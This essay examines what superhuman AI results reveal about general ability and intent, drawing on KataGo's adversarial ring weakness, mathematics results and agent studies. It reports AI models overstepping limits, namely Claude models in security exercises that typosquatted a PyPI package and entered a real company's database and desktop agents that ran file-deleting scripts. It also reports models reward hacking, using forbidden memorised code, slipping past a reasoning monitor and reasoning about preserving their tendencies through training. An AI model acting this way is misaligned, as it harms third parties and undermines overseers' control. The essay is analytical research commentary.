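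KataGo, a later open-source program, is stronger still. It learned by playing against itself, and it combines a neural network with a search. The size of the search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. They trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. During the games, it could only place stones or pass, like any player.

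The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a different attacker, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

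| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo defend against the attacker, but at 10 million visits a move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Even amateurs beat the attacker, yet it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so no single ranking by strength can describe all three results.

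People could also learn the attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, so the weakness was not limited to one network.

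### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo when it used even a modest amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of repair. The first was KataGo's own repair training, which by then had run for longer and included more positions. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. In each case they trained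 new attackers against the finished defender.

| Defender | Visits | Win rate of a newly trained ring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

In the arms race, each defender with at least a little search usually beat all the earlier attackers but tended to lose to the next one, which used a slightly different ring. The variants look much the same to a human player, and it is easy to teach a novice to defend against them. The networks had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning what the rings have in common. The December 2023 version of KataGo also had a weakness unrelated to rings. One attacker induced it to give away two stones for no reason and beat it in 91% of games at 512 visits, though this worked less well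 against deeper search.

Because the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play was the cause. A program that practises only against itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistakes. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes two networks that learned instead from a million games between strong human players. The conventional network still fell for the ring attack in 70% of test games, and the one that included transformer layers did so in 24%, so self-play can't be the only cause. The drop to 24% is encouraging, but every test game began from one of 24 openings that already contained a ring, and the opponent was the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues had found that defending against a fixed attacker is comparatively easy.

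KataGo has since moved to transformers. In its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei describes the new networks as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. But greater strength is poor evidence that the weakness has been fixed, since the May 2024 network was also stronger than its predecessor and still lost more than half its games to a new attacker. Tseng and colleagues tested nothing newer than that network, so their results don't show whether the latest ones have the weakness.

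In ordinary play the programs remain ahead, but perhaps by less than people had thought. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him as saying "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Shin thought KataGo's second move in the first game was slightly bad, but it made a month of preparation useless, and he lost. He won the other two games, although some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He won the last game by playing calmly for territory, and noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind.

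The best player in the world needed a two-stone handicap to win a match against KataGo, but a much weaker player who knew the ring trick could beat an earlier version after giving it a nine-stone handicap. There is therefore no single answer to how good KataGo is at Go, even though the game has fixed rules and a clear winner.

### Blind spots and missing skills

The ring attack mainly shows that KataGo had a *blind spot*, a kind of position within its own task where it played terribly, though people sometimes cite it as proof that Go programs were never really intelligent. Blind spots are different from *missing skills*. KataGo takes in a Go position and produces a move and some estimates about the game. It can't play draughts or explain its moves in English, and removing every blind spot wouldn't change that.

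Narrowness and blind spots can occur separately. Concorde has no blind spots of this kind, because it has a proof whenever it reports that a tour is optimal, but it can only optimise. Language models handle a huge range of tasks, yet Tseng and colleagues list them with image classifiers and Go programs among the systems that fail badly on inputs designed to fool them. A blind spot is therefore weak evidence that a system is narrow, just as breadth is weak evidence that it is reliable.

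A general training method can produce narrow systems. DeepMind used one method, AlphaZero, to produce superhuman players of chess, shogi and Go, but it trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network couldn't play Go. Success in all three games is good evidence that self-play with search suits board games, but it isn't evidence that any of the networks could do anything else.

Another reason the 2018 column gave for doubting that AlphaGo was intelligent was that neither its architecture nor its low-level processing is close to the brain's. Similarity to the brain hasn't proved a good guide to how broad a system's abilities are. Today's language models aren't much like brains either, yet they do many of the things the column found missing, including reasoning with vague information in ordinary words.

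### Theorems from a general model

In the summer of 2026 such models began to produce superhuman results. Around the start of August OpenAI published results on ten long-standing open problems in mathematics. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that Astra, the company's next large language model, produced them during its development and testing. Some mathematicians thought the work fell well short of academic standards. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the text the model generated to find the solutions would have cost customers roughly $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

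The problems came from several fields. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) mentions new limits on what small circuits can compute, a proof that a problem about regular grids of points is hard to solve even approximately, and a simple example of a "non-sofic" group, an algebraic object that mathematicians had not known to exist. Another result concerned a question in quantum computing that Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. He cared deeply about these problems. He had also followed earlier AI results with interest, although some of those problems had meant little to him.

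A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a single unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch, they contain solutions to or progress on 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Willison (2026) reprints a comment by Jake Boggan, who had thought on and off for 24 years about problem 180 in the release, Barnette's conjecture, and compared the news of its solution to hearing that a former girlfriend had died. The conjecture states that on any polyhedron where three edges meet at every corner and every face has an even number of sides, one can walk along the edges, visit each corner exactly once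 and return to the start.

These results are better evidence of general ability than KataGo's wins, for three reasons. First, the model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem. Second, the problems differ far more from one another than Go positions do, since a proof about groups and a proof about circuits use different objects and largely different techniques. Third, people did little to adapt the system to each problem. Cook's team spent months guiding Concorde through one enormous tour, and AlphaEvolve's users have to write an evaluator for each new task, but OpenAI wrote a single prompt for most of the October problems.

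These results are still all in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong, and a model could conceivably be superb at proofs and mediocre at everything else. To rule this out, we need to know what else the same model can do. Outsiders have little evidence about the October model because it is unreleased. Astra is a better case because OpenAI later released it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports leading results in operating computers, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, including 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. No Go program has had leading results across such a range of tasks.

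### Scores that rise together

Models that score higher on one kind of test tend to score higher on others. The research group Epoch AI relies on this correlation for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If a model's rank in coding were unrelated to its rank in science, we could infer very little about either from its score on the index.

Psychologists found more than a century ago that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They call the statistical factor that accounts for this *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this literature.

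Models' scores can share a common factor even if no model has a single ability that underlies all its scores. Suppose a company improves its next model by buying more training data for law, programming and medicine. All three scores will rise, and a statistician who compares the old and new models will find a strong common factor, even if nothing the model learned about law helped it to program. Larger computing budgets could have the same effect. To find out whether one skill supports another, researchers would have to train a model further on one subject and check whether it improves at the others. The mathematics results are useful here because they include fields with little finished work on the exact question for a model to imitate.

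### Where general models are still uneven

Even models that lead on most tests can be weak at related tasks. A scientist's job, for example, includes both proving theorems and judging research plans. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human judges. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one below it.

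With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. We can't conclude that the newer models got worse, and the original 60% may have been partly luck. But the human score of 77% is well outside that range, so the gap between models and people is probably real. The most likely explanation is that mathematics gives quick and certain feedback in training, since a program can check a proof, whereas the quality of a research proposal may not become clear for years. Another possibility is that the experts' labels reflect shared tastes that a model can't infer from the text.

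*GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*, a review of OpenAI's safety report on the model, notes that Astra made no large gains over its predecessor, Sol, on tests of biological capability. The reviewer lowered his estimate of Astra's overall ability as a result, because a huge general improvement should have raised those scores too. The tests may understate Astra's ability, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous biological requests and a refusal can count as a failure.

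### Three ways to measure breadth

Calling a system general requires deciding which tasks count. Researchers have mostly judged generality by how efficiently a system learns new tasks, how it compares with people over a wide range of tasks, or how it does on a fixed list of human abilities.

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce almost any level of it with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, the amount of experience it has had and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. KataGo does badly by this standard. It plays Go brilliantly after more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, but it could not learn another game, however much instruction it received.

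Chollet also devised the ARC tests, which use puzzles meant to be unfamiliar. In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, the puzzles are small games. R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% when it came out, although people could solve every game. Astra has since scored 99.9%. On 96% of the levels it completed, it needed fewer actions than the median human, which is close to what Chollet wanted to measure. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize figures showing that the same model scored only 63% without a special adapter from OpenAI, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. The weights are identical, so the difference of more than 35 points comes entirely from the software around them. Questions about how general a model is are therefore often about the model together with its scaffold.

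In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues rate AI systems separately on performance and generality. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the range of human abilities. They grade performance by comparison with skilled adults. "Competent" means at least as good as the median, "expert" and "virtuoso" mean the top 10% and the top 1%, and "superhuman" means better than everyone. Generality has only two values, narrow and general. The chess program Stockfish is superhuman and narrow, while a chatbot that does most things passably is general at a low level. Separating the scales is useful because superhuman skill at chess doesn't imply general ability. But two values are too few to describe a model that proves new theorems and does no better than chance at comparing research proposals.

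In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their list of abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human testing, and adapted the human tests for machines. Each of the ten abilities contributes up to 10 points to an AI's total score.

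| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now old, so their totals are out of date, but their uneven scores are still informative. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. The total can hide such a gap. A system with full marks in the other nine abilities and zero in storing memories would score 90%, even though it could not retain anything it learned at work.

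*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that fixing the list in advance has an advantage, because nobody can choose the abilities after seeing what a system is good at. It also notes that the measure tests coverage of different abilities but doesn't require them to transfer to new conditions. Such a list would miss failures like KataGo's. If Go were an eleventh ability, KataGo would get full marks, because nobody would think to include a deliberately strange opponent.

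### What to ask about a new superhuman result

A superhuman score on one task is usually less informative about a system's general ability than how the system was built, what else the same system can do, and how well it performs when the task changes.

How a system was built shows how much people tailored it to the task. If the developers wrote the objective function, restricted the moves and trained the system only on that task, we should expect a good narrow system to succeed, and we learn little about how it would do on other tasks. If a model trained mainly on general text solves the problem from a one-paragraph description, the abilities it used must have come from broader training. Intermediate cases are common. A general model may have had intensive extra training on one subject, and companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to tell.

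"The same system" has to mean the same weights with the same tools. A company whose products play chess, predict protein structures and write letters may have three narrow systems. A general model with a command line can download KataGo and become superhuman at Go within minutes. It would be fair to count this as an ability of the whole system, though the system would also inherit KataGo's blind spots. Failures and the number of attempts should count too. The model tried about 4,000 open problems to solve the 372 that made news in October. A 9% success rate on open problems is extraordinary, but a reader who saw only the successes might expect the model to solve the next one.

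Altering a task shows whether a system has learned something that carries over or only what its training covered. The alterations can be small, such as renaming the variables in a mathematics problem, changing a rule of a game or removing a software adapter. Open problems partly serve the same purpose, because nobody has prepared the model for the answer. But random alterations may not be enough. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it for about three years, before Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to look for its mistakes. If nobody has searched for a system's blind spots in this way, a long record of wins shows how it performs against ordinary opponents, and we should be cautious about relying on the system against anyone with a reason to make it fail.

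## What capable behaviour shows about intent

*Intent* means acting in order to bring about an outcome that one represents. People who dig a canal intend to make it, because they have the canal in mind and dig in order to create it. Something can also cause an outcome without intending it, as a river does when it carves a canyon.

Having intent also differs from serving a purpose that somebody else supplied. A lock is designed to keep burglars out, but that aim is the locksmith's. Intent is distinct from consciousness too. A system could choose its actions to bring about a result without feeling anything, and a newborn baby presumably feels hunger long before it can plan to get food.

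A superhuman score shows that a system produces good results on its task. To find out whether it intends them, we need to know why it chose its actions.

### Would it have acted anyway?

People often judge intent by asking what someone would have done if things had been different. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turned this habit into mathematics. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, built on their definition. In its simplest form, an agent that chose action a intended outcome o if, for some other action a′,

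EU(a′, with o guaranteed) ≥ EU(a)

EU is expected utility, the average value of the results to the agent, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are.

In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, so his death is worth 100 to Louis. Going to jail is worth −200, and Louis doesn't care whether Sibella lives or dies. Suppose he expects the bomb to kill both and puts his chance of jail at 10%. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80. For a second Louis, who wants both dead and values each death at 50, it is also worth 50 + 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 80.

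| Who will die anyway | Doing nothing, if Louis wants only Rufus dead | Doing nothing, if he wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

The first Louis would stay at home if Rufus were going to die anyway, because 100 is more than 80. He therefore intends Rufus's death. He would still plant the bomb if only Sibella were going to die anyway, so he doesn't intend her death, although he causes it and knows that he will. (Some legal definitions also count almost certain side effects, as "indirect intent", and by that standard he does intend it.)

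The simple test fails for the second Louis. Guaranteeing either death alone leaves doing nothing at 50, so he would still plant the bomb, and the test implies that he intends neither death. Both papers fix this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that would change his decision if all of them were guaranteed. Here that set contains both deaths, so he intends both. The earlier definition also allowed an agent to intend an outcome it didn't believe it could influence, and Ward and colleagues corrected this.

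An agent can intend the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get beans, work the espresso machine, and stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee is ready. The robot could leave out any of these steps that was going to happen anyway.

Intent also depends on beliefs. In an older philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted but didn't intend it when he hit the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. Blame works differently. If a doctor is too lazy to read a warning and prescribes a drug that kills a patient, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the risk described in the warning, whatever the doctor believed.

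The formula contains only beliefs, preferences and options, so it applies whether or not the system is conscious. But we can't directly look up an AI system's beliefs and preferences, so Ward and colleagues offer a second definition that uses only behaviour. An experimenter changes the situation and sees whether the action changes, much as in Kenton and colleagues' test for agents. The two definitions agree if the agent still chooses the best action after every change. Real systems often don't, and then we can't tell whether they lack the intent or the skill.

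### Cheating by accident and cheating on purpose

A system can come to exploit a flaw in its scoring in quite different ways, even though the exploit looks devious. Researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms have known this for a long time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of their stories, chosen from 90 submissions. In some, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted, and the results satisfied the function as written but not the researcher's intention.

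Suppose a researcher wants a robot that walks, and scores each design by how far its head travels before the robot is lying on the ground. None of the first random designs can walk. One stumbles forward 40 centimetres, while another is a rigid pole two metres tall that topples over, which moves its head about two metres. The algorithm keeps the pole and copies it with random changes, and the taller copies score better. After enough generations, the population consists of very tall poles that fall over.

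No part of this process had the idea of falling over. The changes that made a pole taller happened before anything scored them, and they were no more likely than changes that made it shorter. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution lacks foresight and intentionality. If the researcher gave every design full marks, each existing pole would still fall over as before. Later generations would gradually stop getting taller, so the process as a whole does respond to the score, but only by discarding designs. The exploit shows that the scoring had a loophole and that the search was wide enough to find it.

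Reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before answering, also sometimes get high scores through unwanted shortcuts. Their written reasoning, however, may describe the score, the shortcut and the reason for avoiding it before the model acts. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, late in its reinforcement learning, sometimes still gamed its score after being warned that a human might review the response. In these cases, it often seemed to persuade itself that the warning was a bluff, for instance because the dataset was too large for anyone to check.

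This is better evidence of intent than the pole, because a single run contains both a representation of the outcome and a choice that may depend on it. An experimenter can also change the text or the model's beliefs and see whether the choice changes, whereas no comparable change would have affected a falling pole. When Højmark and colleagues changed o3's beliefs about the grader, its choice changed.

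Without such an experiment, the same kind of behaviour can be ambiguous. Irregular, an AI security firm, tested GLM-5.3, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.AI, on finding flaws that researchers had deliberately inserted into open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. This broke no rule. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly forbade the model to output remembered code, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular interpreted this as reward hacking, meaning that the model got the expected answer by getting round a central rule of the test. That may be right, but a model that knows a passage by heart could also reproduce it out of habit, despite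 the instruction. Offering the model an equally good way to reach the answer without the forbidden code would help to separate the two explanations.

Written reasoning has its own weaknesses as evidence, because models don't write down everything that influences them, and what they write can be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that by the end of one reinforcement learning run, a model's reasoning about how its work would be judged had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to answer simple questions, such as whether it thought it was in training. Training can also make this reasoning misleading. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2026 experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a penalty for drifting too far from the original model caused the model to write reasoning that didn't reflect how it reached its answers.

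The same experiment gives a reason not to read too much into cheating. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had earlier found that models that learned to exploit their scores would also sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. The institute repeated the study with openly available models. These models consistently learned to exploit the score, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs.

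### Do computers want anything?

In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argues that it is a mistake to talk about AI systems' desires. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Fortnow says the book accepts that AI has no wants of its own but argues that we can reason about it as though it did, and then treats a superintelligence as something that acts in its own interest.

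Fortnow thinks of computing in terms of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a device that reads and writes symbols by following simple instructions. Simple instructions can produce behaviour that nobody can predict. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can determine from a program's code whether its output has a given property, except for trivial properties. Fortnow complains that people mistake this complexity for desire. He argued that an AI's seemingly goal-oriented behaviour is "a property of its training" and not evidence of independent agency. He worries more about people who misuse AI or trust it too much.

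A commenter asked whether Fortnow thought human brains do something fundamentally different from computation. If so, what is the mechanism? If not, computation can evidently produce agents that at least strongly appear to have desires, so the simplicity of the individual steps can't rule out desires. This seems to me to defeat the argument from Turing machines.

The point about training still holds, but it concerns where a goal came from, not whether the system has one. A sheepdog rounds up sheep because people bred and trained it to, and it still changes course when a sheep breaks away. Fortnow's word "independent" is harder to dismiss, because a system might pursue whatever its user asks for and have no goal once the task ends.

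Eric Drexler, who had earlier proposed dividing AI into bounded services, argues in *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026) that we expect intelligent things to protect themselves because every intelligence we knew came from evolution. An animal's ancestors all survived long enough to reproduce, so staying alive underlies everything else it does. A neural network's training loss, by contrast, doesn't include the system's own survival. Drexler compares AI development to breeding dogs and cattle, which selects for usefulness to people. He expects AI development to produce "responsive agency" by default, meaning intelligence that acts when somebody gives it a task.

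The philosopher Maarten Boudry sides with Drexler. In *What Does AI Want?*, he blames much of the confusion on the word "goal", which covers both the permanent drives of evolved creatures and the narrow targets of programs. He writes that a language model will sit there until the end of time if nobody asks it anything.

Drexler's claim is about defaults, and he lists exceptions. Models can learn self-preserving behaviour from human text, as Bengio also warns, and reinforcement learning or careless design can produce goal-directed systems. Drexler accepts the argument that almost any final goal gives a system reasons to keep running and acquire resources, but only for systems that really pursue final goals.

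The coffee robot is the best reply to Drexler. It resists being switched off, although nothing selected it for survival, because it can't deliver coffee once it is off. Training that rewards finished tasks could have the same effect on any system that understands what might interrupt it. Drexler's condition allows for this, so the disagreement is about how often training produces systems that pursue an outcome. One of Boudry's readers added that Boudry's picture of a model waiting for input fits chatbots better than agents, which already pursue goals for about an hour at a time. By the reader's figure, that time doubles roughly every seven months.

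Soares argued in 2023 that succeeding at long tasks and wanting are more or less the same thing, if wanting is understood behaviourally, as continually returning to a target whatever gets in the way. He reasoned that the world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan a long project in full. A complete plan for a series of biology experiments would need a branch for every possible result, so in practice something has to keep choosing the next step with the final result in view. Soares added that the target needn't be the one the developers trained for.

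Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied that a system that is good at working out how to get X should be equally good at working out how to get Y. Its user can then change what it "wants" by typing a different request. Christiano didn't object to calling this wanting, but arguments about dangerous AI depend on a want that developers can't control or test for, and he thought Soares's argument switched from the first meaning to the second. A defender of Soares answered that a model with no fixed goal can still be part of a system that has one, if the software around it keeps prompting it for the next step towards the same target.

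Soares's view predicts that an agent on a long task will find ways around obstacles, including obstacles its developers would prefer it to leave alone. If Christiano is right, a new instruction should redirect the agent. Drexler and Fortnow would expect no sign of aims beyond the task.

### Requests an agent should have questioned

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, studied computer-use agents, which operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. They wrote 90 tasks that an agent ought to question or handle with care. A third looked harmless until the agent saw the context, a third left out important details, and a third were contradictory or impossible. A language model judged from each agent's reasoning and actions whether the agent set out to do the undesired thing and whether it succeeded. In a sample of 48 runs, the model agreed with human judges 93.75%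 of the time.

| Model | Set out to do it | Did it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Average of all nine models | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The small Llama model did less damage than GPT-5 mainly because it was worse at using a computer. Telling the agents to consider safety and context, or to stop and reflect before acting, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. These figures don't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably brought out the behaviour, and the models are now old.

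Shayegani and colleagues call this pattern *blind goal-directedness*, and the intent test shows why "blind" is the right word. In one task, agents had to tidy a folder by running one of two scripts. They often guessed from the names and ran one that deleted every file. Deleting the files wasn't their reason for acting, because they would still have had a request to carry out even if the files had been going to disappear anyway.

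In another task, the user asked for a 20,000-gigabyte area of disk space, which was impossible. When the normal menus failed, agents tried powerful system commands, which sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start. This is the stubbornness Soares described, although a better planner would have seen at once that the request was impossible. The goal came entirely from the user, as Christiano would expect.

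### Thirty hours on one exercise

The most detailed evidence from 2026 comes from accidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Each exercise required the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The model was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompt also didn't specify which systems were off limits. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

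The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. It read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a software package whose name was still free on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The model decided to register the name and publish malicious code under it. It needed an email address to create an account, and most email providers required a phone number. It tried many providers, looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number, and eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen outside systems, probably all automatic scanners run by security companies, installed the package. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

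Throughout the run, the model's reasoning mostly described its surroundings as a simulation. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted this as what the model believed. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged each piece of evidence on its own and concluded that 79% came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly described the evidence as real at only about 1% of steps.

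Anthropic then reran the model from points in the middle of the record, with the text changed.

| Change to the record | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the target is real | Said it might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but took the next step outside the exercise about as often (45%) |
| Added a plain statement that the target is live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% |
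| Added a reminder of the permitted targets just before the next step | Stopped in 90% |
| Added the same reminder three steps earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Added no reminder | Stopped in 0% |

By the intent test, the model intended to publish the package, because that was how it planned to get the target's login details. The 15 installations were at first a side effect, but entering the database was a deliberate step. Whether the model intended to break into a *real* company depends on what it believed, as with Louis and the pedestrian. It evidently didn't want to do real damage, because a system that did would have no reason to stop on learning for certain that the target was real. But signs that real harm was likely had little effect on its actions, which Anthropic accurately describes as recklessness.

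Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to proceed when given extra clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goals beyond the exercise, as Drexler would predict. The search for an email address is a good example of wanting in Soares's sense. The reminders partly support Christiano, since one sentence could stop the model, but the effect faded after the model took three more steps. Instructions therefore did control the model, but much less dependably than Christiano assumes.

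These findings warrant caution. Anthropic was assessing its own models, although it has also given the independent evaluator METR wide access to investigate. Another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems in the longer reruns, and language models graded most of the results. The incident also shows that written reasoning can mislead. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage and serious recklessness, and the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

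### Reasoning about one's own training

None of the evidence so far involves an aim beyond the current task, but *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports something closer to one. While reading records of standard tests at Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might change future models. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced in training and make similar actions more likely later. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers hadn't tried to bring the subject up.

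This matters because a model with bad goals, such as one of Redwood Research's schemers, could use the same reasoning to protect those goals by behaving well until training ended. In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted.

The finding is consistent with Drexler's description of gradient descent, which doesn't reward a system for surviving, but it shows that a model can come to reason about preserving its own tendencies without such a reward. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about scores and graders during reinforcement learning. If so, it is one of Drexler's exceptions, and it arose in a widely used model, apparently without anyone intending it. Fortnow could say, probably correctly, that this too is a property of training, but that wouldn't make the reasoning less able to guide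 what the model does.

It is less certain that the reasoning guides the model. A model that has read a lot about AI training might write such sentences and then do what it would have done anyway. The obvious test is to convince the model that nobody will ever train on this record. If it then chooses differently, the effect on future models was part of its reason for acting.

### A route planner, a chess engine and an agent

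A route planner behaves the same whether or not the parcels arrive, so it doesn't intend to deliver them. At most, one could say it intends to find a short tour, since any tour would do if they all took the same time. That intent would concern only a total of driving times from a table, and calling it calculation leaves nothing out. If the van goes off the road, the explanation lies with the map, the driver or whoever wrote the objective function.

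A chess engine that searches ahead has slightly more intent. It protects its queen in order to win, because it would have no reason to prefer moves that keep the queen if every move were certain to win. By the same test, the engine with the remote-controlled socket cuts its opponent's power on purpose. A programmer can read the limits of such an engine's intent from its code, which contains its list of moves and its world model.

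Nobody can list everything that might figure in a language-model agent's reasons. Its training covers rules, graders, security companies and AI training itself, so almost anything could. It is therefore more useful to ask about one outcome at a time than to judge whether the agent has intent in general. For example, a researcher could ask whether an agent published a package to get login details or to harm the people who installed it, then change that outcome and run the agent again. The agent's written reasoning is a good source of ideas about what to change.

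Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to real systems also has to consider unintended harm. Mythos 5 was apparently trying to finish an exercise, and the desktop agents that deleted files were trying to tidy a folder. Help Net Security reports Irregular's advice to check how reliably a model keeps to restrictions before giving it more freedom, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its answers. That advice applies whether or not the model wants anything.
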